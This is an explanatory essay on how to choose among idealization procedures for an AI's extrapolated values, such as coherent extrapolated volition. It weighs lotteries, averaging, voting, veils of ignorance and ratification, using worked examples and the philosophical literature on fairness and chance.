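# Reducing arbitrariness in idealized values: lotteries, averaging, voting, veils and ratification

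## What an idealization procedure is, and when choosing one is arbitrary

Idealized values are the values a person or group would hold after better reflection, with more knowledge, more time to think, fewer errors of reasoning and a clearer view of their own motives. Some moral philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what she would want under conditions like these. Since 2004, AI researchers have also discussed idealized values as a target for very capable AI systems, because people's present wishes are often uninformed, confused or conflicting, and a powerful machine that carried them out literally could do great harm.

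An idealization procedure is a specified way of turning a person's or group's present attitudes into the values they would hold after better reflection. The values it returns are its endpoint. One rough procedure is to read everything relevant and then think for a year, and another is to debate the matter with a thousand copies of oneself. Two procedures may look equally good and still return different endpoints. Whoever builds the system has to pick one, and may have no reason to give the people who would have preferred the other.

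### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, under which an AI would do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A.

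Fred would ask for box B if he knew one more fact, so few people would quarrel with this extrapolation. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. To answer, we have to imagine Fred going through years of schooling, considering moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps becoming cleverer. Yudkowsky expects that Fred would write different code if his life went differently along the way.

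Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so someone has to define a rule that takes in facts about Fred's mind and outputs an interpretation of what he wants. Yudkowsky calls this rule the "dynamic", and it is an idealization procedure in the sense above. The label does not guarantee that the rule captures what Fred wants, since, as he remarks, one could also apply it to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

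CEV applies such a dynamic to all of living humanity and, roughly, acts where the results agree. Yudkowsky meant it only as a first step. Once running, it could rewrite or replace itself if extrapolated humanity wanted something else. He also offered three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he warned were makeshift. Spread is how unpredictable or random the result becomes, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree, at medium distance it would seem obvious to him after long education and argument, and at long distance he could not understand it.

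*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, extrapolates an individual in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge and self-control. On this account, even "know more" seems value-laden, and greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which concerns AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint, and takes as its target many actors who pursue many goals. *Position* (2026) accepts the move from present to idealized preferences, but objects that coherent extrapolated volition still defines correctness as what humanity would want, so nobody can apply the standard without solving the whole problem of extrapolation.

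### Three arguments in six orders

Suppose Mara is about to hear three honest arguments, a, b and c, about what she should value, after which she will settle her views. She will hear all three, and only their order is undecided.

| Order in which Mara hears the arguments | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| abc, acb, bac | X |
| bca, cab | Y |
| cba | Z |

Whenever a comes before c, Mara ends at X. When c comes before a, she ends at Y, unless b comes between them, in which case she ends at Z. For example, a might be an argument that makes her wary of the kind of appeal in c, so that c moves her only if she hears it before a.

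An idealization procedure is path dependent when its endpoint varies with the order of arguments and experiences, or with the advisers a person consults. Path dependence is common in ordinary life. Someone makes a friend at twenty, reads the friend's books, adopts the friend's politics, and at forty defends values that a different friend would have talked her out of. Under far better conditions of reflection, such accidents might stop mattering and most procedures might converge, but nobody has shown whether they would.

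Each of the six orders is a separate idealization procedure. A choice between procedures is arbitrary if it affects the outcome and no reason available to those affected favours the chosen procedure over its rivals. Choosing abc over acb is not arbitrary in this sense, because Mara ends at X either way. Choosing abc over cba changes her values, so it is arbitrary unless she has a reason to favour abc. She would have a reason to hear a first if a corrected a factual mistake on which c relied, but not if a and c are both sound considerations that support different conclusions.

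Low spread does not make the choice of an idealization procedure less arbitrary. If an AI models Mara's reflection and treats all six orders as possible, it will find a good deal of spread. Its programmers could remove the spread by fixing the order abc in advance, but their choice would be as arbitrary as before. Yudkowsky's spread measures variation in the results of one dynamic, so it can miss variation between dynamics.

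### Why accuracy cannot choose the procedure

People usually choose between methods by asking which is more accurate. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, uses the example of a watch to explain why this may not be possible. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check that her watch battery is charged, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, the battery would not matter, because any reading would be right.

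Many defenders of idealized values privilege some of people's responses over others, but they cannot say that the privileged responses are more accurate, since on their view there is nothing further for the responses to be accurate about. As Sobel describes the view in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, subjectivists claim that the relevant sort of desire makes it true that something is good for a person and does not merely track that truth. They still do not want every passing desire to count. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch's later reply to Sobel, opens by observing that philosophers who make values depend on people's responses rarely give that role to all of our actual responses.

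The argument has limits. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes can say that one procedure finds them better than another, though she will have trouble checking. Subjectivists can reply that even if an object's colour depends on how people see it, one may still specify normal light and normal eyes as the conditions that count. That seems right, but the analogy supports favouring some conditions of reflection without showing which ones. There is also a fairly settled practice about what counts as normal light, but no equally settled practice for reflection on values.

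If we can't choose a procedure for its accuracy, we need other reasons to choose it. Some of these reasons are instrumental. Fred should know where the diamond is, whatever he values. *Position* generalizes this: accuracy and competence are preconditions for almost any goal, and CEV already presupposes them when it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. So it isn't arbitrary to prefer a procedure that doesn't feed people falsehoods to one that does. But Mara has the facts in all six orders, and they don't settle how much weight she should give to a tidy principle against a stubborn intuition, whether she should decide when she is calm or when she is moved, or whether her reading should include a novel that has no factual errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists.

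Mara could also choose the procedure herself, based on her present views. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about values. Even if she is not, it is unclear why her preferences about procedures should override all her others. Suppose she favours long, dispassionate deliberation, then learns that it would leave her indifferent to her own children. She might reasonably count that against the deliberation, but she could not do so if her present view of procedures were treated as final.

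The remaining option is to use the procedure that Mara would choose if she were already idealized, but that raises the question of how to idealize her for that purpose. Yudkowsky recognized this circularity and allows only a stepwise version, in which we ask what Mara would count as wisdom if she knew more, then ask the wiser Mara the same question, and repeat until the answer stops changing. The final answer may well depend on the starting point. The final Mara's approval is also weak evidence for the process, since a thorough enough brainwashing would leave its victim grateful for it. And any version of the process could be extended. If ten copies of Mara are to deliberate for a century, somebody will ask why not a thousand copies, or a thousand years.

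*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and that people disagree about them too. Resolving that disagreement requires further preferences of the same kind, so the regress either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends. Moral theories that define values as whatever a correct procedure of rational construction yields have the same problem, because the philosophers Korsgaard, Scanlon and Habermas propose different procedures with very different results, and no data on human behaviour can show whose is right.

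The dilemma is weaker if people disagree less about procedures than about values, and Arbital's defence of CEV rests on the hope that they do. Two physicists may disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on the experiment that would settle it. However, they trust the experiment because the electron has a mass to measure, and a subjectivist about value has no such reason to trust an idealization procedure. Still, it is easier to agree on a method when nobody knows what result it will give, whether or not there is an independent fact to find.

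### Seven remedies and a test for them

Yudkowsky did not expect a single correct starting point. He wrote that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might settle into different final ones, each self-consistent, or might all converge on much the same endpoint. A CEV might survey the possible starting procedures, extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one obviously stands out. If several remain, each the best by its own criterion, he is content with any of them as long as people end up somewhere good to live. He acknowledges that the programmers would still be making a choice, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

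He would allow programmers about three tries, because trying another procedure when they dislike a result is a way of steering the outcome. He equates three tries to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he would consider trying sixteen procedures in search of a good one a sign of incompetence. Arbital also argues against a dozen tries, because the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. By the same measure, a programmer who is free to set Mara's order has six options but only three possible endpoints, so he has 1.6 bits of influence over what she will value.

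Yudkowsky's tolerance will satisfy people who could live with X, Y or Z. For those who could not, there are seven remedies.

- A lottery picks the procedure at random, so that nobody steers the choice.
- Averaging runs a whole set of procedures, an ensemble, and blends their endpoints according to a weighting that fixes each one's share.
- Voting lets a rule choose among the endpoints, with the idealized selves or their delegates as voters.
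- A veil of ignorance has people choose the procedure without knowing which of the people affected by it they will be.
- Order independence admits only procedures that reach the same endpoint in whatever order the same inputs arrive.
- A rule of unanimity acts only on invariant conclusions, the value judgments that every procedure in the chosen set returns.
- Ratification puts a menu of procedures before actual people, who approve one before anyone runs it or before its result takes effect.

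The sceptical argument about idealized values also applies to these devices, most plainly to averaging, random picking, voting and veils. Someone has to decide which weights the average uses, which options the lottery includes, which voting rule counts the votes, and what the people behind the veil know. Answering that the best voting rule is whichever one the best voting rule would select is circular. But a sceptic can consistently grant that some devices are worse than others. People who cannot agree on the best voting rule may still unanimously reject one under which every one of them loses horribly. The circularity therefore gives no reason to treat all the devices alike, since someone can be unsure which is best and still be certain that some are bad.

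So it is not enough to show that a remedy involves some further choice, since all of them do. The worry is relocation, in which a remedy removes one arbitrary choice but depends on another that is no better supported. Three questions separate relocation from real reduction:

1. What inputs does the remedy still need?
2. How much does the outcome vary with them?
3. Can anyone defend them to the people who lose by them?

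Other people may lose if an AI acts on Mara's endpoint and they have to live with the result. Mara as she now is may also lose, if the endpoint drops something she cherishes.

A lottery for Mara needs a list to draw from and a chance for each item on the list. If each of the six orders gets an equal chance, she ends at X half the time, at Y a third of the time and at Z a sixth of the time. If each endpoint gets an equal chance, Z comes up twice as often and X less often. Both lotteries seem even-handed, so anyone who cares about Z will want to know why the orders should set the odds. If X, Y and Z share a judgment, such as that cruelty for amusement is wrong, Mara reaches it whatever the odds, so the choice of odds makes no difference to that judgment. The choice of list could still matter, because a fourth argument that nobody thought to include might take her, in some orders, to an endpoint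 without that judgment.

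## Arguments for drawing lots among procedures

Philosophers have mostly developed the case for drawing lots by considering goods that some people must go without, such as one kidney that two patients need equally badly. Spiekermann, in *Good Reasons for Losers*, reports wide agreement that a lottery is appropriate only if the good cannot be divided without spoiling it and there are more claims than units. The choice of an idealization procedure for an AI that affects everyone may meet both conditions. Suppose Mara favours long, solitary deliberation, Ivo favours a procedure in which people reflect with their families, and the two procedures lead to different values. The AI can act on only one set of values.

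### Equal claims and equal chances

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when, if ever, fairness requires a random choice between people. He set out a fuller theory in *Fairness* (1990), which Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, reduces to one principle for the simplest cases: treat equal claims equally. A claim is a reason for giving someone a good that we owe to that person. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative, so if two patients have equal claims to a kidney, it is perfectly fair to give it to neither but not to give it to one of them. But fairness competes with other considerations, and wasting a kidney is usually worse than being somewhat unfair. A coin toss is a compromise in which one patient still goes without but both have the same chance, which Broome describes as a surrogate satisfaction of their claims. The toss is therefore less fair than withholding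 the kidney but fairer than simply giving it to one of them.

An AI can also withhold action, following neither Mara's endpoint nor Ivo's. Yudkowsky wanted something like this for a young AI when people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or self-contradictory. Instead of guessing, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Whether withholding is better than a draw depends on how much everybody loses by waiting. Piller points out that rivals sometimes prefer to go without. Two children may each prefer staying at home to having the other's outing win the toss, and two competing states may both prefer that a prestigious project go to neither. States could easily feel the same way about whose values a powerful AI serves.

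Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, had already used the fairness of lotteries against expected utility theory, under which a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from axioms, one of which requires a society's choices to obey that theory. Suppose it is worth 1 to society if Mara gets the kidney and 1 if Ivo does. A fair toss is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving Mara the kidney outright or using a toss that favours her nine to one. Diamond thought that this contradicts people's sense of justice, since they prefer the fair toss. Changing the values cannot make the toss worth more than the better outright choice, because an average never exceeds the larger of the values being averaged.

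A defender of expected utility can include how the winner was chosen in the description of each outcome. "Mara wins a fair toss" might be worth 1.2 and "Mara wins because the surgeon likes her" only 1, which would make the toss the better choice. But the extra 0.2 only reflects the opinion that tosses are fair, and that opinion still needs an argument.

Part of that argument is about whether to judge fairness before or after the draw. Before the toss, Mara and Ivo each have a one-half chance of getting the kidney, but afterwards one has it and the other has nothing, just as if the surgeon had decided. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, denies that fairness applies directly to prospects and risks, and holds that only what people end up with counts. If he is right, a draw among idealization procedures isn't fair in itself, though it could still be useful.

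### Who holds the claim

Any claims here belong to the people who favour a procedure or will have to live with its endpoint, not to the procedures themselves, and this affects the odds a lottery should use. Suppose 90 people favour Mara's procedure and 10 favour Ivo's. An even draw gives each of the 100 people a half chance of getting her way. We could instead draw one person at random and use the procedure she favours, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. Everyone then has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding, but Mara's side has a 90% chance of getting its way and Ivo's has 10%.

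Both draws treat equal claims equally, but they differ in whether those claims are to a favoured result or to an equal say. Piller notes that Broome's theory leaves that question open. Broome also thinks that, apart from fairness, claims should be satisfied, and that it is better to satisfy more of them. This favours giving the 90 what they want without a draw.

It is also unclear whether favouring a procedure gives anyone a claim. In Piller's example, he needs an onion for his dinner. He may have a claim to one from a neighbour he has helped, but not from strangers, however much he needs it. Mara's wish about how an AI should idealize her own values seems like a real claim, as in the neighbour case, whereas her wish about how it should idealize Ivo's seems more like wanting a stranger's onion. If the AI is idealizing only Mara's values, there are no competing claimants, so Broome's argument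 does not apply unless we treat her conflicting sympathies as if they were separate people. The other arguments for lots do not depend on claims.

### Keeping bad reasons out

Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that lots are valuable because they keep improper reasons out of a decision. Spiekermann, who reports the argument, calls this a sanitizing effect. A programmer with even a rough idea of where each procedure leads may choose the one that suits his politics, perhaps without noticing. Tossing a coin prevents this, and a biased coin works just as well if nobody knows which side it favors when they decide what heads will stand for.

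However, this protection covers only the draw itself. Spiekermann imagines an official who can either give a good to one claimant or hold a lottery between that claimant and a second. She might hold the lottery because she secretly favours the second. A company whose preferred procedure would lose any vote has the same motive to propose a draw. A draw also excludes good reasons, so it makes sense only after people have used any good reasons they have to shorten the list.

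Somebody must also run the draw honestly. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, retells the story of Darius, who agreed with his rivals that the empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius rigged the contest by having his horse meet a mare there beforehand. Elster recommends using a past event, which nobody can influence any more, and letting one party name the event while another decides which result stands for which option. The second precaution matters most if one party, such as an AI with a stake in the outcome, knows far more than the others about how the event turned out.

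### When reasons run out

Elster links lotteries with uncertainty, indifference, indeterminacy and incommensurability. He says that if we have no reason to take one option rather than another, we might as well choose at random. He thinks people resist this because they would rather go through the rituals of reason than accept its limits. The argument fits idealization procedures well, since there may be no fact about Mara's true values that would make one procedure more accurate than another. It also applies to Mara on her own, because it doesn't depend on people having competing claims.

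But running out of reasons doesn't obviously call for a lottery. In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. As Cass Sunstein quotes them, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take. When we have no such preference, as with two identical tins of soup, we pick, and shoppers do this without drawing lots. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from a formal lottery and treats it as needing a different kind of justification from choosing. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, sees no convincing reason why a rescuer who can save only one of two people must draw lots rather than pick one on a whim. He grants that a lottery may settle the matter efficiently and make a hard decision easier to bear. A lottery also has a practical advantage when the decision affects strangers, because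 they can inspect a draw, unlike a whim.

Yudkowsky's paper on coherent extrapolated volition contains a small lottery. An AI program's random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start off its random processes, might affect the future enormously. He jokes that one seed could make you ruler of Australia. He sees no point in fighting over this, so he would roll thirteen six-sided dice to set the seeds and then auction the dice on eBay. His two example seeds are 32-bit numbers. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, and thirteen is the fewest dice with at least that many possible results.

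Nobody knows which random seed would suit them, so nobody has grounds to complain about choosing one at random. Procedures are different, because people can often guess roughly where they lead. Yudkowsky leaves the choice of extrapolation procedure to the programmers' best judgment rather than to a lottery.

Picking also depends on the picker staying the same. In a later essay, Ullmann-Margalit uses the word "opting" for decisions that are likely to change a person's beliefs and values so much that she becomes a different person. If Mara lives through one of the procedures, she is opting, because the procedures may seem equally good to her today but will leave her with different standards for judging what she did. If the AI only simulates her reflection, she stays the same, but the AI then acts for her on values she doesn't hold, so this decision isn't much like picking a tin of soup either.

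### One draw, many draws or a division

Suppose Mara's side and Ivo's side have equal claims, and the AI has 100 units of resources to spend on their endpoints. Each side has a favourite project that needs one unit a year for ten years in a row. The AI could draw lots once for all 100 units, draw separately for each unit, or give each side 50 units.

| Method | Each side's expected share | Share it actually gets | Chance that ten particular draws in a row go its way |
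|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for everything | 50 | 100 or 0 | 1 in 2 |
| A fresh draw for each unit | 50 | between 40 and 60, about 96% of the time | 1 in 1,024 |
| Division | 50 | 50 | no draws needed |

Dividing resources is fair in its outcome as well as in the chances it gives each side. It is also better for both sides when each additional unit is worth less to them than the last. If the first 50 units are worth 7 to Mara and all 100 are worth 10, she would rather have 50 for certain than a half chance of 100, which is worth only 5 on average. So the more divisible the stakes are, the weaker the case for a draw. A single draw does better if each side's project needs more than half the resources, because an even split would then give neither side anything it wants. Repeated draws avoid the all-or-nothing result, but they may spoil plans that take years, and one side may keep dismantling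 what the other has built.

Some questions about values can't be settled by dividing the world. If Mara's endpoint forbids cruelty to animals anywhere, she doesn't get half of what she wants when Ivo's half of the world allows it. Yudkowsky considered giving everyone an individual AI-granted wish instead of one collective result, and objected that somebody would first have to decide how the individual shares interact. The arrangement would then be a "one-way hatch", since people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. Any mistake the programmers made about the boundaries would be permanent. Under division, the programmers would therefore no longer choose the endpoint, but they would still choose the boundaries.

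New claimants create another difficulty for a single draw. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case by the philosopher Gerard Vong in which sailors A and B fall overboard and the ship has one buoy. B wins a draw for it, but before anyone throws it, C and D fall in. On Broome's account, as Vong reads it, A has had his chance, so only B, C and D draw again. Over both draws, A and B each have a one-in-six chance, while C and D each have one in three merely because they fell in later. Vong would hold a new draw with a one-in-four chance for each sailor, but then B gains nothing from winning the first.

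Le Blevennec adopts a suggestion from Broome. A, who lost the first draw, stays out of the second. B, who won it, gets a half chance in the second draw, and the newcomers C and D get a quarter each, which gives all four a quarter overall. In general, if *k* people entered the first draw and *n* people in total now have equal claims, the first winner should get a chance of *k*/*n* and each newcomer 1/*n*. If 8 billion people drew for an AI's values and another 8 billion were later born with equal claims, the first winner would keep only a half chance. People who want one draw to settle the future therefore have to explain why those born later have no claim or a weaker one.

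### Whether a chance is worth anything

The idea that a draw gives everyone something has met strong criticism. Wasserman (1996), in *Let them Eat Chances*, objects that nobody can eat chances. Henning makes a similar objection using the example of several hungry people and one can of food. If everyone is given a can-opener before one person gets the can, everyone has good reason to want an opener, but it would be a mean joke to tell the losers that at least they got one.

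He also asks you to imagine that a rescuer has already written down the name of the person he will save, and that you think it is equally likely to be your name or the other person's. If you care only about surviving, you have no reason to pay for a coin toss instead. Someone who would pay is counting the same 50% chance twice, once as a prospect of survival and again as a gift. The chance also has no value once it has failed. A loser would gladly accept a second toss at worse odds, and would not object that it cancelled her earlier, better chance.

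I find Henning's argument hard to answer if a chance is supposed to be a share of the good. Once the AI acts on Ivo's endpoint, Mara is no better off for having had a half chance of hers. But some arguments for lots survive the criticism. Wasserman himself thinks a lottery can express impartial respect for the claimants, and Stone's argument concerns the decision-maker and does not depend on what the losers receive.

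### What to tell the losers

Spiekermann offers another argument, which does not treat chances as goods. A loser can ask why she should accept the result, and a good draw lets us truthfully answer that the odds were fair and she could easily have won. Equal odds alone don't guarantee such an answer. Dutch universities used to allot some places by lottery, and Spiekermann imagines an official who reuses those lottery numbers 25 years later to decide which of two people gets a scarce good. The loser was as likely as anyone to have drawn a low number. But with a lower number he would have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different man, so telling him that he could have won means little.

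By this standard, a draw for an AI's values can be justified well to people alive at the time but poorly to their grandchildren. A different result would have changed how the world developed, and other people would probably have been born in the grandchildren's place.

Even those alive at the time may find the answer unsatisfying. The patient who loses the toss for a kidney agrees that a kidney is worth having, and can be glad that it saved someone. But if Mara thinks Ivo's endpoint is monstrous, she didn't want anyone to have it. Fair odds show that the selection was impartial, but they do not make the endpoint less monstrous to her. A defender of lots can reply that the same is true of elections, and that people often accept results they deplore because the alternative is fighting. Whatever people feel about coin tosses, avoiding a fight seems a decent reason to put up with moderately bad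 results, but a poor reason to put up with catastrophes.

One problem with a draw is that it can treat unequal procedures as equals. Suppose Mara rates the endpoints of two procedures at 10 and 9, and that of a third, which permits torture, at −1,000. A draw that gives the third a 1% chance and splits the rest evenly is worth about −0.6 to her, so she would be better off with an AI that did nothing, which she rates at 0. One remedy is to exclude such procedures before the draw. Another is to give better-supported procedures better odds, as Broome would do with stronger claims. Elster mentions a precedent in Georgia's land lottery of 1832, which gave orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and heads of families two chances instead of one. Either remedy requires people to judge which procedures are better and to turn that judgment into odds, and people who could agree on that judgment in detail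 would have little need for a draw.

### Who fills the urn

As Elster observes, someone has to decide to hold a lottery, and someone must also decide which outcome stands for which option. A second lottery could settle the matching, but its outcomes would need matching too, so eventually someone has to choose without a lottery. That choice is arbitrary, but it does little harm because no one can use it to steer the result. Nobody knows how the coin will land, so letting heads stand for Mara's procedure gives her no advantage.

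The list of entries is easier to exploit. If Mara's allies enter three slightly different versions of solitary deliberation beside Ivo's single procedure, and each entry has the same odds, Ivo's chance falls from a half to a quarter. Drawing a person instead of a procedure prevents this, because a group of 90 people has the same combined odds after it splits into three camps. But someone then has to decide who counts as a person for the draw. Yudkowsky raises this question about infants, people with Alzheimer's disease and chimpanzees. He would start from the humans alive today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to admit the chimpanzees.

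## Arguments for choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose an idealization procedure without knowing who they are. If Mara cannot tell whether she is Mara or Ivo, she has no motive to back solitary deliberation just because it suits Mara. She can still act on her other reasons, whereas a lottery would take the choice away from everyone.

### Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's parties

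The economist William Vickrey sketched the idea in 1945. Harsanyi arrived at it independently in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and returned to it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagines an observer who compares ways of arranging a society and believes she has an equal chance of being each person in it, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she obeys expected utility theory, she will prefer the arrangement with the highest average utility, because her expected utility equals that average. Harsanyi thought this followed "without any additional ethical postulates" (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*).

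Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, count this as one of Harsanyi's three arguments. Diamond's complaint about fair coin tosses concerned a different one, but Harsanyi later used the veil to answer such complaints. He argued that tosses are superfluous because the great lottery of life has already given every child an equal chance of being each individual. If he is right, a draw among idealization procedures adds no fairness. But nobody took part in that earlier lottery. Mara never had a real chance of being Ivo, so if she loses, the chance Harsanyi says she had was only imaginary.

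John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used a thicker veil. His parties choose principles for society's basic institutions. They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, race, talents, religion or idea of a good life, and they cannot estimate the probability of being any particular person. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then allow only inequalities that most benefit the worst off, which he called the difference principle. His argument relies on maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst result is best. He thought maximin suited people who cannot estimate the odds, who care little about gains above a decent minimum, and who might otherwise end up with something intolerable.

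The choice of an idealization procedure for a powerful AI has at least the first and last of these features, because nobody knows the odds and some people may find some of the endpoints monstrous.

### Equal chances against the worst case

Suppose Mara, Ivo and a third person, Noor, must choose how an AI will extrapolate everyone's values before acting on them. The scores below show how well each would fare. What such scores could measure is a separate problem, but assume for now that they make sense.

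| Procedure | Mara | Ivo | Noor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Harsanyi's observer multiplies each person's score by one third, adds the results and chooses P. She would switch to Q only if she thought she had a more than 50% chance of being Ivo, with the remaining chance split evenly between Mara and Noor. A chooser who follows maximin takes Q, and would still take it if P gave Mara and Noor 1,000 each and Ivo 3.9.

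Some rules fall in between. The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but gives more weight to worse positions. If the worst-off person gets five ninths of the weight, the middle one three ninths and the best-off one ninth, P is worth about 3.2 and Q wins. With more equal weights of four, three and two ninths, P is worth about 4.1 and wins. Weithman rejects Buchak's theory in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* because he thinks the parties should not reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

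Philosophers also dispute what the parties would choose if they had no probabilities at all. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that they would still not choose Rawls's principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that rules of rational choice for one person carry over to a group.

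So the veil alone is not enough to choose between P and Q. Whoever sets it up has to add a rule about risk, and experiments on what people choose behind a veil show which rules people like rather than which is right. The veil does exclude some options, though. A procedure that gives Mara 9 and the others nothing has an average of 3 and a worst case of 0, so every rule above ranks it below Q, and only someone who knew she was Mara would want it.

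### Ranking endpoints without values

A party behind the veil needs values to choose between procedures, because she has to judge which one gives the better result. Rawls's veil hides her values, and here the procedure is supposed to supply them, so she has no basis for choosing. If she instead keeps her present values, she will favour whichever procedure preserves them.

Rawls faced a milder version of this problem and answered it with primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that the argument needs these goods to be neutral between people's aims, and that the veil cannot make them so. Income, for example, does more for someone who wants to run a business than for someone who wants to live in a monastery. Primary goods help even less in choosing among endpoints.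 Suppose one endpoint would have the AI fill the galaxy with new people and another would leave the galaxy untouched. If both left everyone now alive with the same income and liberties, a party who counts only primary goods would have to rank them equally, although people would care a great deal which one the AI pursued.

Another answer, which assumes less than primary goods do, relies on people's interests in the process itself. Mara presumably wants accurate information, which serves almost any goal. She also presumably wants nobody to manipulate her or leave her out, and she wants mistakes corrected. These interests rule out a procedure that works by flattery or one that consults only the programmers. But they can't decide between solitary reflection and reflection with one's family, since both could satisfy them all. Some of these interests are also less widely shared than they look.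 A novice in a religious order may want her superiors to steer her thinking, and would not call it manipulation.

The answer closest to Harsanyi's is to judge Mara's, Ivo's and Noor's situations each by that person's own endpoint and then take the average, so nobody has to share anyone else's values. But Harsanyi's observer takes people's tastes as given, whereas P and Q would produce different tastes. Suppose that P and Q would lead the AI to bring about two different worlds, and that the average scores are as follows.

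| | Judged by the endpoints P returns | Judged by the endpoints Q returns |
|---|---|---|
| World that P leads to | 5 | 3 |
| World that Q leads to | 4 | 6 |

Each procedure wins when judged by its own endpoints. If we scored each one that way and compared the results, Q would win by 6 to 5, but this would reward procedures for making people easy to please. A procedure that left everyone content with whatever happened would get full marks. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) discusses the everyday version of this problem, citing Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to deprivation. Averaging the two columns with equal weight would give Q's world 5 and P's world 4, but giving equal weight to possibilities leads to paradoxes when there is more than one way to list them.

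Averaging also needs a common scale for different people, and the choice of scale can reverse the result. If Ivo's satisfaction in the first table is measured in units a fifth as large, his 1 becomes 5 and his 4 becomes 20. P now gives 9, 5 and 5, and Q gives 4, 20 and 4. Averaging with equal chances now favours Q, by about 9.3 to 6.3, and maximin favours P, by 5 to 4. Each rule now favours the other option, though nothing about Ivo has changed. A defender of either rule therefore has to explain how much satisfaction for Ivo equals a given amount for Mara, when the two may have ended up with quite different values.

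### Disagreement that survives the veil

Even parties who agree on the scores may disagree about what to do with them. Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues argue in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* (2014) that a veil removes disagreement that comes from self-interest but not deeper moral disagreement, which takes on a different structure. One party might think that nobody should bear a heavy loss for the sake of others, while another thinks that all gains and losses count alike. Neither is defending her own share, so offering either of them a larger one would not settle the disagreement.

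Rawls avoids this by making his parties so alike that one can speak for all, but then whoever describes that party decides her attitude to risk. Muldoon and colleagues look instead to consensus models. In a standard model, each party gives some weight to the other's opinion and moves towards it, repeating this until they agree.

Suppose the first party judges procedures only by the worst case and the second only by the average. If they agree to give the worst case a weight of *w* and the average the rest, P is worth *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 5, and they will choose Q whenever *w* is above one quarter. If they defer to each other equally, they will settle on one half and choose Q. They will choose P only if the first party defers more than three times as readily as the second. So they would still choose Q even if they deferred quite unequally, though not if P and Q were closer. It's harder to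 say why either party should defer at all when neither has made a mistake.

*Veiled Disagreement* suggests that people decide whether to defer by considering every detail of their dispute except which side each of them is on, and then asking how reliable each side is. This could help two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis, since doctors have track records. People who disagree about how much risk is acceptable have no comparable record, unless there are facts about value for them to get right.

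### Advice to a programmer whose values you reject

Yudkowsky's test in the CEV paper lets people remember who they are, but he would delete a person's own name from any advice they give before reading it. His example is Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Dennis cannot recommend himself, so the best general policy he can recommend is to ignore people who make demands like his.

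In the harder case, al-Qaeda programmers have the skill to build a superintelligence and enough humility to fear their own mistakes. One asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew building one, so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam, and proposes that they follow it themselves. A colleague would tell him to study the Qur'an and implement it, but another replies that the American would never take that advice. They need advice he could accept, and their best argument for it would be that he would want them to follow it too.

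Yudkowsky then applies the test to himself by asking what he would advise the terrorists to do. He thinks they in turn would advise him to extrapolate a wiser self rather than trust his present one, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims.

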